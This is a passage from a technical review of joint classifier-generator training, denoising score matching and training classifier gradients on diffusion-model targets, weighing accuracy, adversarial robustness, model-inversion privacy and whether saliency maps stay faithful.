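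EB-JDAT gained robustness but lost accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy averaged 90.37% over three runs, 5.7 points below standard training. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 12.4 points below standard training (68.32% against 80.73%), and its accuracy under attack was 35.57%. These are still better trade-offs than those of the ordinary adversarial methods in the comparison. The most accurate of those methods scored 87.74% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 55.52% under attack.

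Jiang and colleagues also tested a version built on JEM++ with parts of the loss removed. Without the term for $p_\theta(x)$, accuracy fell from 90.37% to 89.84%, accuracy under attack stayed at about 64.6%, and FID rose only from 39.67 to 42.57. When they also removed the middle factor, FID jumped to 173.53 and training collapsed at epoch 41. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing photographs with their altered copies, and little came from the Langevin samples.

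EB-JDAT makes the density of a slightly altered copy of a photograph as close as possible to that of the original, whereas score matching puts a peak at each photograph. If the gradient maps of a network trained with EB-JDAT looked clean, it would more likely be because its density is flat near the photographs than because its score is accurate.

### Learning the score by removing noise

Denoising score matching avoids both the trace of the Hessian and the Langevin sampler. It uses a link between a density and the best way to clean a noisy image. Let $\tilde x=x+\sigma\epsilon$ be a photograph with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The density of noisy images is an average over all the photographs that might lie underneath:

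$$p(\tilde x)=\int p(x)\,\mathcal N(\tilde x;\,x,\sigma^2)\,dx$$

Differentiating the Gaussian $\mathcal N$ with respect to $\tilde x$ multiplies it by $(x-\tilde x)/\sigma^2$. Dividing the result by $p(\tilde x)$ turns the integral into an average over photographs, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy image:

$$\nabla\log p(\tilde x)=\frac{\mathbb E[x\mid\tilde x]-\tilde x}{\sigma^2}$$

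This is the Tweedie-Miyasawa formula. The average $\mathbb E[x\mid\tilde x]$ is also the denoiser with the smallest possible mean squared error, so we can compute the score of the noisy images from the optimal denoiser, and vice versa.

If we add noise of variance 1 to samples from the earlier Gaussian with mean 5 and variance 1, the best guess of the original value after observing $\tilde x=7$ is 6, halfway between the observation and the mean. The formula then gives a score of $(6-7)/1=-1$. This matches the score of the noisy data at 7, which is $-(7-5)/2=-1$ because their variance is 2. The score at 7 was −2 without noise, so the method learns the score of slightly blurred data, and the blur shrinks with $\sigma$.

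For training, one adds known noise to a photograph and adjusts the model to minimise

$$\mathbb E\,\big\lVert\sigma\nabla\log p_\theta(\tilde x)+\epsilon\big\rVert^2$$

This is ordinary regression because the noise $\epsilon$ is known. It needs one gradient with respect to the pixels, then a derivative of the whole loss with respect to the weights.

The loss constrains the model's gradient only weakly when the noise level $\sigma$ is low. An error of length $\delta$ in the gradient raises the loss by $\sigma^2\delta^2$, so at $\sigma=0.1$ an error of length 1 adds only 0.01. A saliency map uses the gradient at a clean photograph, where $\sigma$ is zero and the loss constrains the gradient least, so good denoising is weaker evidence about saliency maps than it might seem.

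### A network that classifies forwards and denoises backwards

Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, built a single network that classifies and denoises images. A forward pass gives the class probabilities, and a backward pass to the pixels gives $\nabla\log p_\theta(\tilde x)$. Adding $\sigma^2$ times this gradient to the noisy image denoises it. The loss is the cross-entropy plus the denoising error, averaged over many noise levels, with no weight to tune between the two terms.

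The network does not read the density off the logits as JEM does. Its last layer computes features $h(\tilde x)$, and from these come logits $w_i^\top h$ for the classes and a separate log-density for the image:

$$\log p_\theta(\tilde x)=-\tfrac12\big(w_0^\top h(\tilde x)\big)^2-\log Z$$

The joint log-density of image and class is the sum of this expression and $\log p_\theta(i\mid\tilde x)$. Its gradient is the class-conditional score that training shapes. The raw logit $w_i^\top h$ has a different gradient. Adding the same function to every logit leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, and the denoising term uses a different output, so neither loss directly fixes that function. The usual logit map therefore lacks the guarantee that the generative term was supposed to provide. The gradient of the joint log-density has the guarantee but includes the marginal score. The class-probability gradient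 doesn't include the marginal score and isn't affected by the function shared across logits.

Ordinary classifiers make poor denoisers when run backwards, so Thiry and Guth changed an 18-layer ResNet in four ways:

- They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation function, which took accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.0% to 96.3%.
- They replaced batch normalisation, which behaves differently in training and in use, with group normalisation, which depends only on the image itself. With batch normalisation the joint network had an accuracy of 11.9%, barely above guessing.
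- They removed the constant offsets (biases) from the layers, which helps a denoiser work at noise levels it has not met. Accuracy rose from 95.9% to 96.3%, although denoising got very slightly worse.
- They added side connections, shortcuts that make the backward pass resemble a U-Net, the usual design for denoisers. Without them accuracy was 94.0%.

Each figure comes from changing one element of the finished network. Together they show that the choice of architecture can reduce accuracy more than the generative term does.

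The finished network reached 96.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained only to classify and 96.3% when trained jointly to classify and denoise. The difference is 20 images out of 10,000, which is within sampling error, so it is safer to conclude that denoising did no measurable harm than to conclude, as Thiry and Guth do, that it improves classification. An ordinary ResNet18 reached 96.5%. At $\sigma=25$, the denoised images had a slightly lower signal-to-noise ratio with joint training (29.00 decibels) than when the network was trained only to denoise (29.28 decibels).

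On ImageNet, at the full 224 by 224 pixels, the joint network reached 68.6% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for an ordinary ResNet18. Part of this 1.2-point gap may come from the changed architecture. Joint training took 208 hours on one graphics card instead of 96, and 1.3 hours instead of 0.7 on CIFAR-10. The generative term therefore roughly doubled training time, far less than JEM's twentyfold increase. The joint network is the only method here that its inventors ran on all of ImageNet at full resolution.

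The joint network withstood adversarial attacks better than a ResNet18 trained only to classify, but not as well as JEM. Its samples were worse than those of ordinary diffusion models.

The two halves of the loss are also computed on different images. For classification, Thiry and Guth used noise of up to 20 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and augmentations that blend photographs or paste pieces of one into another. For denoising, they used natural photographs with noise from 1 to 100. They admit that this contradicts the idea of a single joint density, but it raised accuracy considerably and did not harm denoising. Strictly, the result is a classifier and a density model that share most of their weights, and nothing forces the two to depend on the same parts of a photograph.

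### The class-probability gradient as a difference of denoisers

The Tweedie-Miyasawa formula also holds within a class. Let $D(\tilde x)=\mathbb E[x\mid\tilde x]$ be the best denoiser for images in general, and $D_i(\tilde x)=\mathbb E[x\mid\tilde x,i]$ the best denoiser for an image known to belong to class $i$. By Bayes' rule, the class-probability gradient is the class-conditional score minus the marginal score. Substituting the formula for both scores gives

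$$\nabla\log p(i\mid\tilde x)=\frac{D_i(\tilde x)-\tilde x}{\sigma^2}-\frac{D(\tilde x)-\tilde x}{\sigma^2}=\frac{D_i(\tilde x)-D(\tilde x)}{\sigma^2}$$

The class-probability gradient is the denoiser's output with the class label minus its output without the label, divided by $\sigma^2$, because the noisy image cancels in the subtraction. A class-probability map for "dog" therefore shows which pixels of the denoised image change when the denoiser is given the label "dog".

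The two-Gaussian example shows how this works. Let each clean class have a variance of ½ in both coordinates and let the noise also have a variance of ½, so that the noisy classes have unit variance and means of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), as before. The noisy point is again (0.5, 2):

| Quantity at (0.5, 2) | First coordinate (informative) | Second coordinate (uninformative) |
|---|---|---|
| Denoised, given class 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
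| Denoised, class unknown | 0.48 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.27 | 0 |
| Difference divided by $\sigma^2=½$ | 0.54 | 0 |

Both denoisers halve the second coordinate because 2 is unusual for either class, and the subtraction removes that correction. The last row matches the class-probability gradient computed earlier from the scores.

Thiry and Guth illustrate how small the difference can be for photographs. They denoised a CIFAR-10 test image containing noise of $\sigma=50$, once with the class and once without. The results looked nearly the same, and the difference had to be magnified 500 times to be displayed. If the magnified picture fills the brightness range of 255, the two denoised images differ by about half a brightness level at most, although the denoiser was removing noise of around 50 levels. Nearly all of the class-conditional score would then be marginal score, and a map of it would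 look almost the same for "dog" as for "cat".

However, noise this strong is unusual, and the classification half of the training only used noise up to 20, so the network had little chance to learn how the class should matter at 50. The share could be larger for clean photographs, particularly ambiguous ones. Still, the picture shows that the marginal score can dominate in a network trained on real images, not just in Gaussian examples, where this is easy to construct.

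The identity also connects clean gradients with robustness. An attacker changes an image along the class-probability gradient, so a robust network needs this gradient to be small. According to Thiry and Guth, this means that when there is little noise, the class-conditional denoiser must mostly ignore a label that doesn't match the image. For example, given a slightly noisy image of a dog and the label "cat", it should still output a dog.

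### Counterfactuals as negative samples

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) kept JEM's contrast between real and generated examples but changed how the generated ones are made. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that would receive a different output. For a rejected loan applicant, it might be the same application with less debt. The simplest ones can be useless, because a tiny, unrealistic change is often enough to flip a neural network's output.

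In each round of training, gradient descent turns some of the training examples into counterfactuals for a randomly chosen target class. These take the place of the Langevin samples in the loss:

$$\underbrace{\ell(f(x),y)}_{\text{cross-entropy}}+\lambda_1\underbrace{\big(f_t(x')-f_t(x^+)\big)}_{\text{contrast}}+\lambda_2\underbrace{\ell(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y)}_{\text{adversarial}}+\lambda_3\underbrace{\big(f_t(x')^2+f_t(x^+)^2\big)}_{\text{stabiliser}}$$

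Here $x'$ is a counterfactual for class $t$ and $x^+$ is a real example of that class. The contrast term lowers the logit of the counterfactual and raises that of the real example until the two are hard to tell apart. The adversarial term trains the classifier to keep the original label for unfinished counterfactuals, as long as the search has changed no feature by more than a small limit. The last term stops the logits from growing without bound.

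Altmeyer and colleagues tested the method with small networks on nine datasets: four artificial datasets, four tables on income, housing and credit, and the handwritten digits of MNIST. They call a counterfactual plausible if it lies close to real examples of its target class, whether or not a person finds it convincing. The average distance to such examples fell by 59% for one artificial dataset, by about 10% for three of the four tables and by 6% for MNIST. It did not change significantly for the income table or for one artificial dataset. A second measure, which compares whole distributions, fell by up to 94%, but its error bar for MNIST was three times as large as the estimate.

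These gains are partly a result of the setup, because the loss penalises counterfactuals that differ from real examples and the main results use the same type of counterfactual generator in training and testing. But the tests use new data, so the networks did more than memorise corrections. Counterfactuals also became harder to find. For the income table, the search succeeded in 68% of cases, down from 99%.

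Altmeyer and colleagues report that accuracy on unaltered data was largely unaffected, except on the *Give Me Some Credit* dataset, where it fell substantially. Because the ordinary network's accuracy there dropped quickly under attack, they suggest that meaningless associations had inflated it. But an association that improves accuracy on new test data is statistically real, even if it is fragile.

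The method also gives some direct evidence on whether a generative term changes which features a classifier uses. Altmeyer and colleagues excluded certain features, such as a person's age, from the contrast term. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the data, this makes a linear classifier less sensitive to the excluded features relative to the others. The proof works because the contrast term increases the weight of features whose averages differ between the classes. It does so whether a feature belongs to the object or the background. If dogs appear on grass more often than other animals do, the term would strengthen the classifier's use of green pixels as well as fur.

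Altmeyer and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to check the effect in their neural networks. The measured sensitivity to the excluded features fell for eight of the nine datasets, though the confidence intervals overlapped for three of these. For MNIST, where they excluded the top and bottom five rows of pixels, sensitivity fell from 0.35 to 0.17. For *Give Me Some Credit*, it rose from 0.16 to 0.71. This check assumes that the attributions are faithful, so it cannot test whether they are.

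### Does the accuracy cost carry over to tables?

Nearly all energy-based classifiers have been image classifiers, and their loss of accuracy might be specific to images. In *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of joint model on 29 datasets, most of which had 2,000 rows or fewer. One of their reference classifiers is the JEM network trained with cross-entropy alone, so comparing it with JEM isolates the effect of the generative term.

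They tested JEM with its original sampler, extended to handle categories as well as numbers, and a newer version that needs no sampling during training. The newer version disturbs each row of the table, disturbs the result again $M$ times, and minimises

$$\log\Big[w+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M e^{E(x)-E(x_j)}\Big]$$

where $x_j$ are the disturbed copies and $w$ is a constant that steadies the estimate. With $w=1$ and a single copy, the loss is 0.69 if the row and the copy have the same energy, and 0.05 if the real row's energy is lower by 3. Training therefore digs a valley around the data without a Langevin sampler, whose instability was the main practical obstacle for JEM.

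According to d'Hondt and colleagues, the energy-based models "classify competitively" but generate less realistic rows than other kinds of joint model. Joint training therefore does not seem to inevitably cause the large accuracy losses seen in some adversarially trained image classifiers. But "competitively" describes a ranking among many methods, so the models may still lose a point or two of accuracy, as JEM did on photographs.

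The weaker samples matter more for explanations, because a joint model's gradients are supposed to be informative as a result of the model learning the data density well. On tabular data, the energy-based models classified well but modeled the density comparatively poorly. Across all model types, a single joint model was rarely preferable to a separate classifier and generator with the same computing budget.

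### Accuracy costs against matched baselines

The following table compares each method with the closest baseline its inventors or later researchers report. Differences are in percentage points.

| Method | Data | Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Joint accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | CIFAR-10 | Same network | 93.6% | 92.9% | −0.7 |
| JEM | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | Same network | 78.0% | 74.9% | −3.1 |
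| JEM | CIFAR-100 | Same network | 74.2% | 72.2% | −2.0 |
| JEM | SVHN | Same network | 96.6% | 96.7% | +0.1 |
| SADAJEM | CIFAR-10 | Standard training | 96.10% | 96.03% | −0.1 |
| EB-JDAT | CIFAR-10 | Standard training | 96.10% | 90.37% | −5.7 |
| EB-JDAT | CIFAR-100 | Standard training | 80.73% | 68.32% | −12.4 |
| Classification-denoising | CIFAR-10 | Same network | 96.1% | 96.3% | +0.2 |
| Classification-denoising | ImageNet | ResNet18 | 69.8% | 68.6% | −1.2 |
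| Counterfactual training | Nine small datasets | Same network | – | – | Small, except on one credit dataset |

The method with adversarial training loses the most accuracy, while those without it lose at most 2 points on the full datasets. The score-matching penalty of Srinivas and Fleuret lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 5.8 points at its main setting and 2.6 at its best one, so the other ways of fitting a density seem to reduce accuracy no more than this penalty does, and sometimes reduce it less. The networks and training schedules differ too much to rank the methods more finely.

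Thiry and Guth argue on theoretical grounds that joint training should do best when data are scarce. For a large number $n$ of training examples, the expected error of a classifier is roughly $b+v/(2n)$, where $b$ is the error remaining with unlimited data and $v$ determines how much error the limited number of examples adds. Joint training has a $b$ at least as large as that of ordinary training, because it has to compromise between fitting the labels and modeling the images, but its $v$ is no larger, and usually smaller, provided the network can represent the true density.

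JEM's results are the opposite of what the theory predicts. With only 4,000 labelled photographs, the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.7 to 3.1 points, and adding the remaining photographs without their labels did not improve accuracy. JEM's sampler only approximates maximum likelihood, and its network surely cannot represent the true density of photographs, so these results do not refute the theory, but they suggest that its conditions are hard to meet in practice.

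None of these five papers measured the quality of saliency maps, and a better density is at most indirect evidence about explanations. Grathwohl and colleagues came closest to looking at gradients when they synthesised cars from noise. Jiang and colleagues evaluated accuracy, robustness and samples. Thiry and Guth mentioned better interpretability as a possible benefit of a log-density but did not test it. Altmeyer and colleagues drew Integrated Gradients maps only to check the excluded features, and d'Hondt and colleagues scored prediction and generation.

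## Teaching a classifier gradients taken from a diffusion model

Joint training changes a classifier's gradients as a by-product of learning a density. A more direct method is to choose a target for each gradient and train the classifier to match it. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023), the published version of the 2022 preprint mentioned earlier, used this method to test whether classifiers whose gradients look meaningful to people are also robust to adversarial attacks. Researchers already knew that adversarial training produces such gradients, so the test required producing them without it.

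### A loss on the gradient's direction

For an image $x$ with label $y$, they minimise

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{C}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla f_i(x),\,t_i(x)\big)\Big)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second uses cosine similarity to compare the logit gradient for class $i$ with a target gradient $t_i(x)$. Every class has its own target, so for a photograph of a dog, one target shows how to make the image more like a dog and another how to make it more like a cat. The network trains on the original photographs with the usual random crops and flips, but never on noisy or attacked copies. Summing over 100 classes takes a lot of computation, so on CIFAR-100 each update uses 10 randomly chosen classes.

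The cosine depends only on direction. The gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) have the same cosine with any target, so only the cross-entropy controls the steepness of each logit. The target's scale therefore doesn't have to match the network's. Ignoring scale also makes no difference to a single logit map, which one rescales for display anyway.

The lengths of the logit gradients do matter for a log-odds map, which subtracts some of these gradients from others. Suppose the targets for dog and cat point along (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both logit gradients have length 1, their difference is (1, −1), and the two pixels are equally bright. If the cat gradient is ten times as long, the difference is (1, −10), although the cosine loss for both classes is still zero. This couldn't happen if dog and cat were the only classes, because their exact class-probability gradients would point in opposite directions.

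### Simple targets

Three of the targets need no generative model. Each is a representative image $r$ of the class minus the photograph, $t_i(x)=r-x$, so it points from the photograph towards the class:

- a single training image of the class, the same one for every photograph
- the average of all training images of the class, possibly multiplied by a constant
- the training image of the class that is closest to the photograph in pixel values

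For a Gaussian class with unit variance, the class-average target is exactly the class-conditional score, so in the two-Gaussian example it includes the large entry for the uninformative coordinate.

Ganz and colleagues first tried the nearest-neighbour target on artificial data. They placed 6,000 points on a straight line in the plane, in clusters that alternate between two classes. Each target connects two points on the line, so it also runs along the line. A small network classified all the test points correctly, whether or not it was trained with the targets. Under an attack too weak to move a point into the other class's region, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0%, while the network trained with the targets was 75.5% accurate. The ordinary network's boundary ran close to the data, so a small step off the line was enough to cross the boundary.

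### The difference between two scores

The fourth target comes from a diffusion model, which estimates the score of noisy images with or without a class label. By Bayes' rule, subtracting one estimate from the other leaves the class-probability gradient at the noisy image $x_t$:

$$t_i=\nabla\log p(x_t\mid i)-\nabla\log p(x_t)=\nabla\log p(i\mid x_t)$$

This is another form of the difference of denoisers from the previous section. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), a survey, describes it as the gradient of an implicit classifier defined by the ratio of the two models, so the network learns to match the gradients of that classifier. Ganz and colleagues trained a single diffusion model for both scores, using an extra "no class" label, so that the two estimates have the same scale.

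The noise level needs care. The one-dimensional example with unit-variance classes at −2 and +2 shows why. The table gives the exact target for the class at +2 after adding noise, once at an input well inside that class and once at an input well inside the other:

| Variance of the noise | Target at $x=3$ | Target at $x=-3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00002 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
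| 99 | 0.019 | 0.021 |

Without noise, the target at 3 is so small that a slight error in either score would outweigh it. The cosine loss ignores length, so it would train the network on this error as strongly as on a large, accurate target. At a variance of 99, the target is nearly the same for both inputs, so it contains almost no information about the particular image. Ganz and colleagues saw both problems in photographs and chose an intermediate noise level.

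The classifier works on clean images, so this choice requires Ganz and colleagues to assume that $\log p(i\mid x)\approx\log p(i\mid x_t)$. At a medium noise level, however, the target is the gradient of a classifier for blurred photographs, in which fine detail such as fur texture counts for less. The assumption also concerns log-probabilities, whereas the method uses their gradients, and two functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes. Ganz and colleagues also rejected low noise levels partly because the resulting targets looked meaningless, so some of the plausibility of the final maps comes from that selection.

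A classifier may also be unable to match a diffusion network's output exactly, because a logit gradient is always the gradient of some function and the network's output need not be. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) treats a similar kind of copying as a projection, in which training finds the gradient field closest to the diffusion model's output. The paper also reports that learned scores are approximately gradients, which suggests that the mismatch is small.

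### Why cross-entropy is not enough

A classifier's probabilities can be nearly correct while their gradients are wrong, as in the sine ripple example. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* uses similar ripples to construct classifiers whose probabilities approach the true ones while the error in their gradients grows without limit. For sufficiently smooth classifiers, the paper proves that the gradient's mean squared error is at most about $d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\varepsilon^2$ measures the average error in the probabilities. Making $\varepsilon^2$ a hundred times smaller therefore lowers the bound only tenfold, and the paper shows that this rate cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

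Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*, measured the problem on two interlocking crescents of points, where the true gradient is known. After training with cross-entropy alone, the class-probability gradient was off by 0.19 on average for one class and 0.18 for the other. Adding a loss that trains this gradient directly reduced both errors to 0.05. They designed the loss to improve generated images, which it did on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The reduction in error supports the premise that training a classifier's gradient can correct errors that remain after training on labels alone.

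### Background pixels

The score-matching penalty of Srinivas and Fleuret pushes a classifier's logit gradients toward the class-conditional score, which includes the marginal score. The diffusion target for these gradients leaves the marginal score out, so it is zero on a patch of sky that looks the same whatever animal stands in front of it.

In the two-Gaussian example, one can compare three networks from the earlier discussion at the point (0.5, 2), averaging the cosine over the two classes. The first column uses the exact class-probability gradient as the target, without the approximation from noise:

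| Network | Cosine with class-probability gradient | Cosine with class-conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect density model | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$ | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Two identical logits | 0.00 | 0.89 |

The perfect density model does badly on the diffusion target because its logit gradients point mostly along the uninformative coordinate. The network with identical logits, which cannot classify at all, gains nothing from the diffusion target either. In this respect the diffusion target is better for explanation, since a network can't match it merely by adding the same function to every logit.

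If the logit gradients equalled the class-probability gradients in length as well as direction, the network's marginal score would be zero. Its implicit density would then be flat, making television static as probable as a photograph. Clean logit maps from this method would therefore not show that the network is a good density model.

Ganz and colleagues' pictures of the targets fit this account. The three simple targets show ghosting because each is one image subtracted from another, background included. The diffusion targets concentrate on the object and show features of the requested class, such as a horse. But grass that appears mainly with dogs does not cancel, so it stays in the target.

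### Accuracy and robustness

The table compares standard training, training with the diffusion target, and adversarial training under attacks that change an image by a limited Euclidean distance (at most 0.5 on CIFAR and STL images). The last two columns give accuracy under AutoAttack, and all figures are percentages. ViT, a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer are image classifiers without the usual convolutions. STL has only 5,000 training photographs, each 96 by 96 pixels.

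| Data and network | Standard, clean | Diffusion target, clean | Adversarial, clean | Diffusion target, attacked | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.61 | 78.56 | 86.79 | 55.39 | 60.82 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 80.51 | 85.75 | 72.81 | 61.02 | 42.99 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.32 | 81.93 | – | 42.03 | – |
| CIFAR-10, MLP-Mixer | 72.05 | 63.04 | – | 35.97 | – |
| STL, ResNet-18 | 82.60 | 74.79 | 54.99 | 65.96 | 46.04 |
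| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.36 | 55.94 | 58.05 | 29.25 | 30.51 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 61.19 | 57.40 | – | 25.21 | – |

None of the standard networks in the table got more than 2.4% right under attack, so the answer to the original question is yes, at least for these targets. Training with the diffusion target even beat adversarial training on STL and with the ViT.

Clean accuracy fell sharply with a ResNet-18, by 15.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 18.4 on CIFAR-100. The score-matching penalty had lowered the same type of network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 5.8 points. Ganz and colleagues were aiming for robustness, though, and a weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less. Only the ViT improved, by 5.2 points. They suggest that the extra loss term acted as a regulariser, which a flexible network trained from scratch on a small dataset badly needs.

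Of the four targets, the diffusion target gave the most robust networks in every comparison. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, networks trained on the simple targets had 42% to 47% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 55% for the diffusion target, but their clean accuracy was slightly higher (79% to 81%). With the ViT, the simple targets gave 14% to 15% accuracy under attack, compared with 61% for the diffusion target.

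Ganz and colleagues also added the loss to two kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The gains were larger with TRADES, an established method, in a Wide ResNet. Accuracy rose by 2.24 points under attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, the type used in training, and by 5.25 points under attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, which were not used in training. Accuracy on clean images rose by 1.55 points. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy rose by 0.91 and 3.89 points under the same two types of attack but fell by 1.25 points on clean images.

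Gradient training took less than half the time of adversarial training with seven attack steps per image. That excludes the time needed to train the diffusion model, which is several hours on CIFAR-10, and to compute a target for every image and class.

All these figures concern robustness. Ganz and colleagues judged the gradients by eye because, they said, no quantitative measure of perceptual alignment existed. They changed test images step by step to raise the probability of a chosen class and looked for features of that class in the result. Like the GAN-test, this is only indirect evidence about a saliency map, and they did not test faithfulness.

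The robustness figures still show that the gradient loss changed how the classifier decides, in addition to any change in how its logit maps look. An attack succeeds by changing the class probabilities, and adding the same function to every logit doesn't affect those, so such a function could not explain the figures.

### The circularity objection

A saliency map is normally informative because nobody chose in advance what it would show, but here the training loss teaches the classifier to match gradients taken from a diffusion model. If the classifier's gradient outlines a dog, that may be because the diffusion model has learned what dogs look like, and the map may reveal little about why the classifier answered "dog".

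A gain in robustness after gradient training doesn't show that the network has acquired the target's knowledge of the classes. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) used the same kind of cosine loss on ImageNet, but its target was a map of the photograph's edges, which is the same for every class and contains no knowledge of dogs or cats. Training a Swin Transformer this way still raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 35%, compared with 56% for adversarial training, while its clean accuracy fell from 84.19% to 76.80%.

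Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured how strongly the maps correlate with the edges, for both the logit gradient and the gradient of the loss:

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Logit gradient and edges | Loss gradient and edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Adversarial | 56% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Edge target | 35% | 0.61 | 0.39 |

With standard and adversarial training, the two correlations are almost equal. With the edge target, the logit map follows the edges much more closely than the loss gradient does. An edge pattern common to all the logits would produce this gap, because it cancels in the loss gradient. If that is the cause, part of the improvement in the logit map is unrelated to the network's decisions. The diffusion target is less prone to this problem because it differs between classes.

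However training shaped it, the gradient $\nabla f_i(x)$ is still the true rate at which the logit changes with each pixel. If the loss moved the gradient from the grass to the dog, then the logit really has become less sensitive to small changes in the grass.

This reply is correct, but it covers only small changes. Consider again the network that detects arthritis from a hospital's tag on the radiograph. Let $u$ be the brightness of the tag, 1 if it is present and 0 if not, and suppose the logit contains the term

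$$\frac{10}{1+e^{-20(u-0.5)}}$$

Removing the tag lowers the logit by almost exactly 10. But the curve is nearly flat at $u=1$, with a slope of 0.009, so the tag would be almost invisible in a saliency map, which makes the map misleading even though the gradient is accurate.

Gradient training could encourage this arrangement. At a medium noise level, a small tag may be too blurred to affect the diffusion target, in which case any gradient at the tag lowers the cosine similarity. Cross-entropy still rewards using the tag. A classifier can satisfy both losses if its response is flat near the tag's usual brightness and steep elsewhere. Nobody seems to have shown that networks do this, but Ganz and colleagues' experiments would not have detected it. Their main attack on CIFAR-10, if spread evenly, could change each pixel value by about 2 brightness levels out of 255, which is far less than erasing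 a tag or painting over a lawn would require.

A search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that trains a classifier's input gradients on diffusion scores to explain its decisions. Later work has mostly copied other things from diffusion models, such as their internal features. *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) trains a classifier's internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model, using a tenth of the training data, and reports better robustness and generalisation. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds a similar alignment of features to adversarial training on synthetic images. Neither method sets a target for the input gradient, so the circularity objection does not apply to them in the same form, but they also do not guarantee a readable saliency map.

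### Aligned gradients and privacy

A gradient that contains more information about a class is also more useful to an attacker. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face-recognition network tries to reconstruct the faces it was trained on. Modern versions use the network's gradients to search an image generator's outputs for a face that the network scores highly as a chosen person.

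Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether cleaner gradients make such attacks easier in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. They used the decoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to estimate the directions along which an image can change and still look natural. They then fine-tuned face-recognition networks with a loss that rewards gradients along these directions. The alignment score in the table is the length of the gradient's component along these directions divided by the gradient's total length. Attack success is the percentage of reconstructions that pass as the intended person.

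| Model | Alignment score | Test accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.175 | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| A | 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| B | 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| C | 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

Attack success was 2.8 points higher for model B than for the standard network, even though accuracy was 2.8 points lower. More accurate networks usually leak more, so the lower accuracy may have hidden part of the effect. Attack success then fell for model C, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the network's poorer generalisation. The effect is modest, and each row represents a single model. Even in model C, 84% of the gradient's squared length lay outside the natural directions.

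Leaving a network's gradients noisy is weak protection, because an attacker can also reduce the noise without changing the network's training. Peng and colleagues did this by averaging the gradients over 50 slightly cropped, flipped or rotated copies of each image. In a separate test at higher resolution, the averaging raised attack success against one ResNet-18 from 81.5% to 93.8%.

The result is also weak evidence against the circularity objection. Stable Diffusion's decoder supplied the natural directions but no information about which face belongs to which label, so the identity of the reconstructed person had to come from the classifier. If alignment had only added generic facial features to the gradients, it should not have helped the attacker recover a particular person's face. The gain was only 2.8 points, but it suggests that aligned gradients can reveal more of what the classifier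 itself has learned.

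## Studies that vary the strength of the training pressure

In Peng and colleagues' face-recognition networks, moderate alignment helped the attacker, but the most strongly aligned network leaked less than the standard one, which suggests that the effect has a limit. Comparing the standard network with only one aligned network would not have shown this reversal, and the result would have depended on which aligned network the researchers chose.

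A sweep trains the same network many times and changes only the strength of the training pressure. It can show whether more pressure keeps improving the gradient maps and where accuracy starts to fall. It also allows a fairer comparison between methods. The same weight can have different effects under different penalties, so a sweep lets researchers compare the maps at equal accuracy instead.

In an early study, *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) compared three noise levels. They used randomized smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input, and altered ImageNet photographs step by step to raise the logit of another class. At a noise standard deviation of 0.25, the alterations were scattered features of the new class, while at 1 they tended to form a single coherent object. More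 noise also lowers accuracy, but comparing three levels by eye is not enough to find the best one. The averaging also smooths the gradient by itself, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of training.

### Robustness training at many strengths

Srinivas and colleagues ran a much larger sweep in 2023, to test their theorems about robustness and gradients that lie along the data manifold. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with three objectives, each at many strengths and with ten random seeds:

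- gradient-norm regularization, whose strength is the penalty's weight $\lambda$
- randomized smoothing, here meaning training on photographs with added Gaussian noise, whose strength is the noise level
- adversarial training, whose strength is the largest Euclidean distance by which an attack may change a photograph

Their supplement adds a fourth objective, which penalises the squared change in the network's outputs when noise is added to the input. For small noise this is nearly the same as gradient-norm regularization, because the average squared change is about the noise variance times the squared gradient norm.

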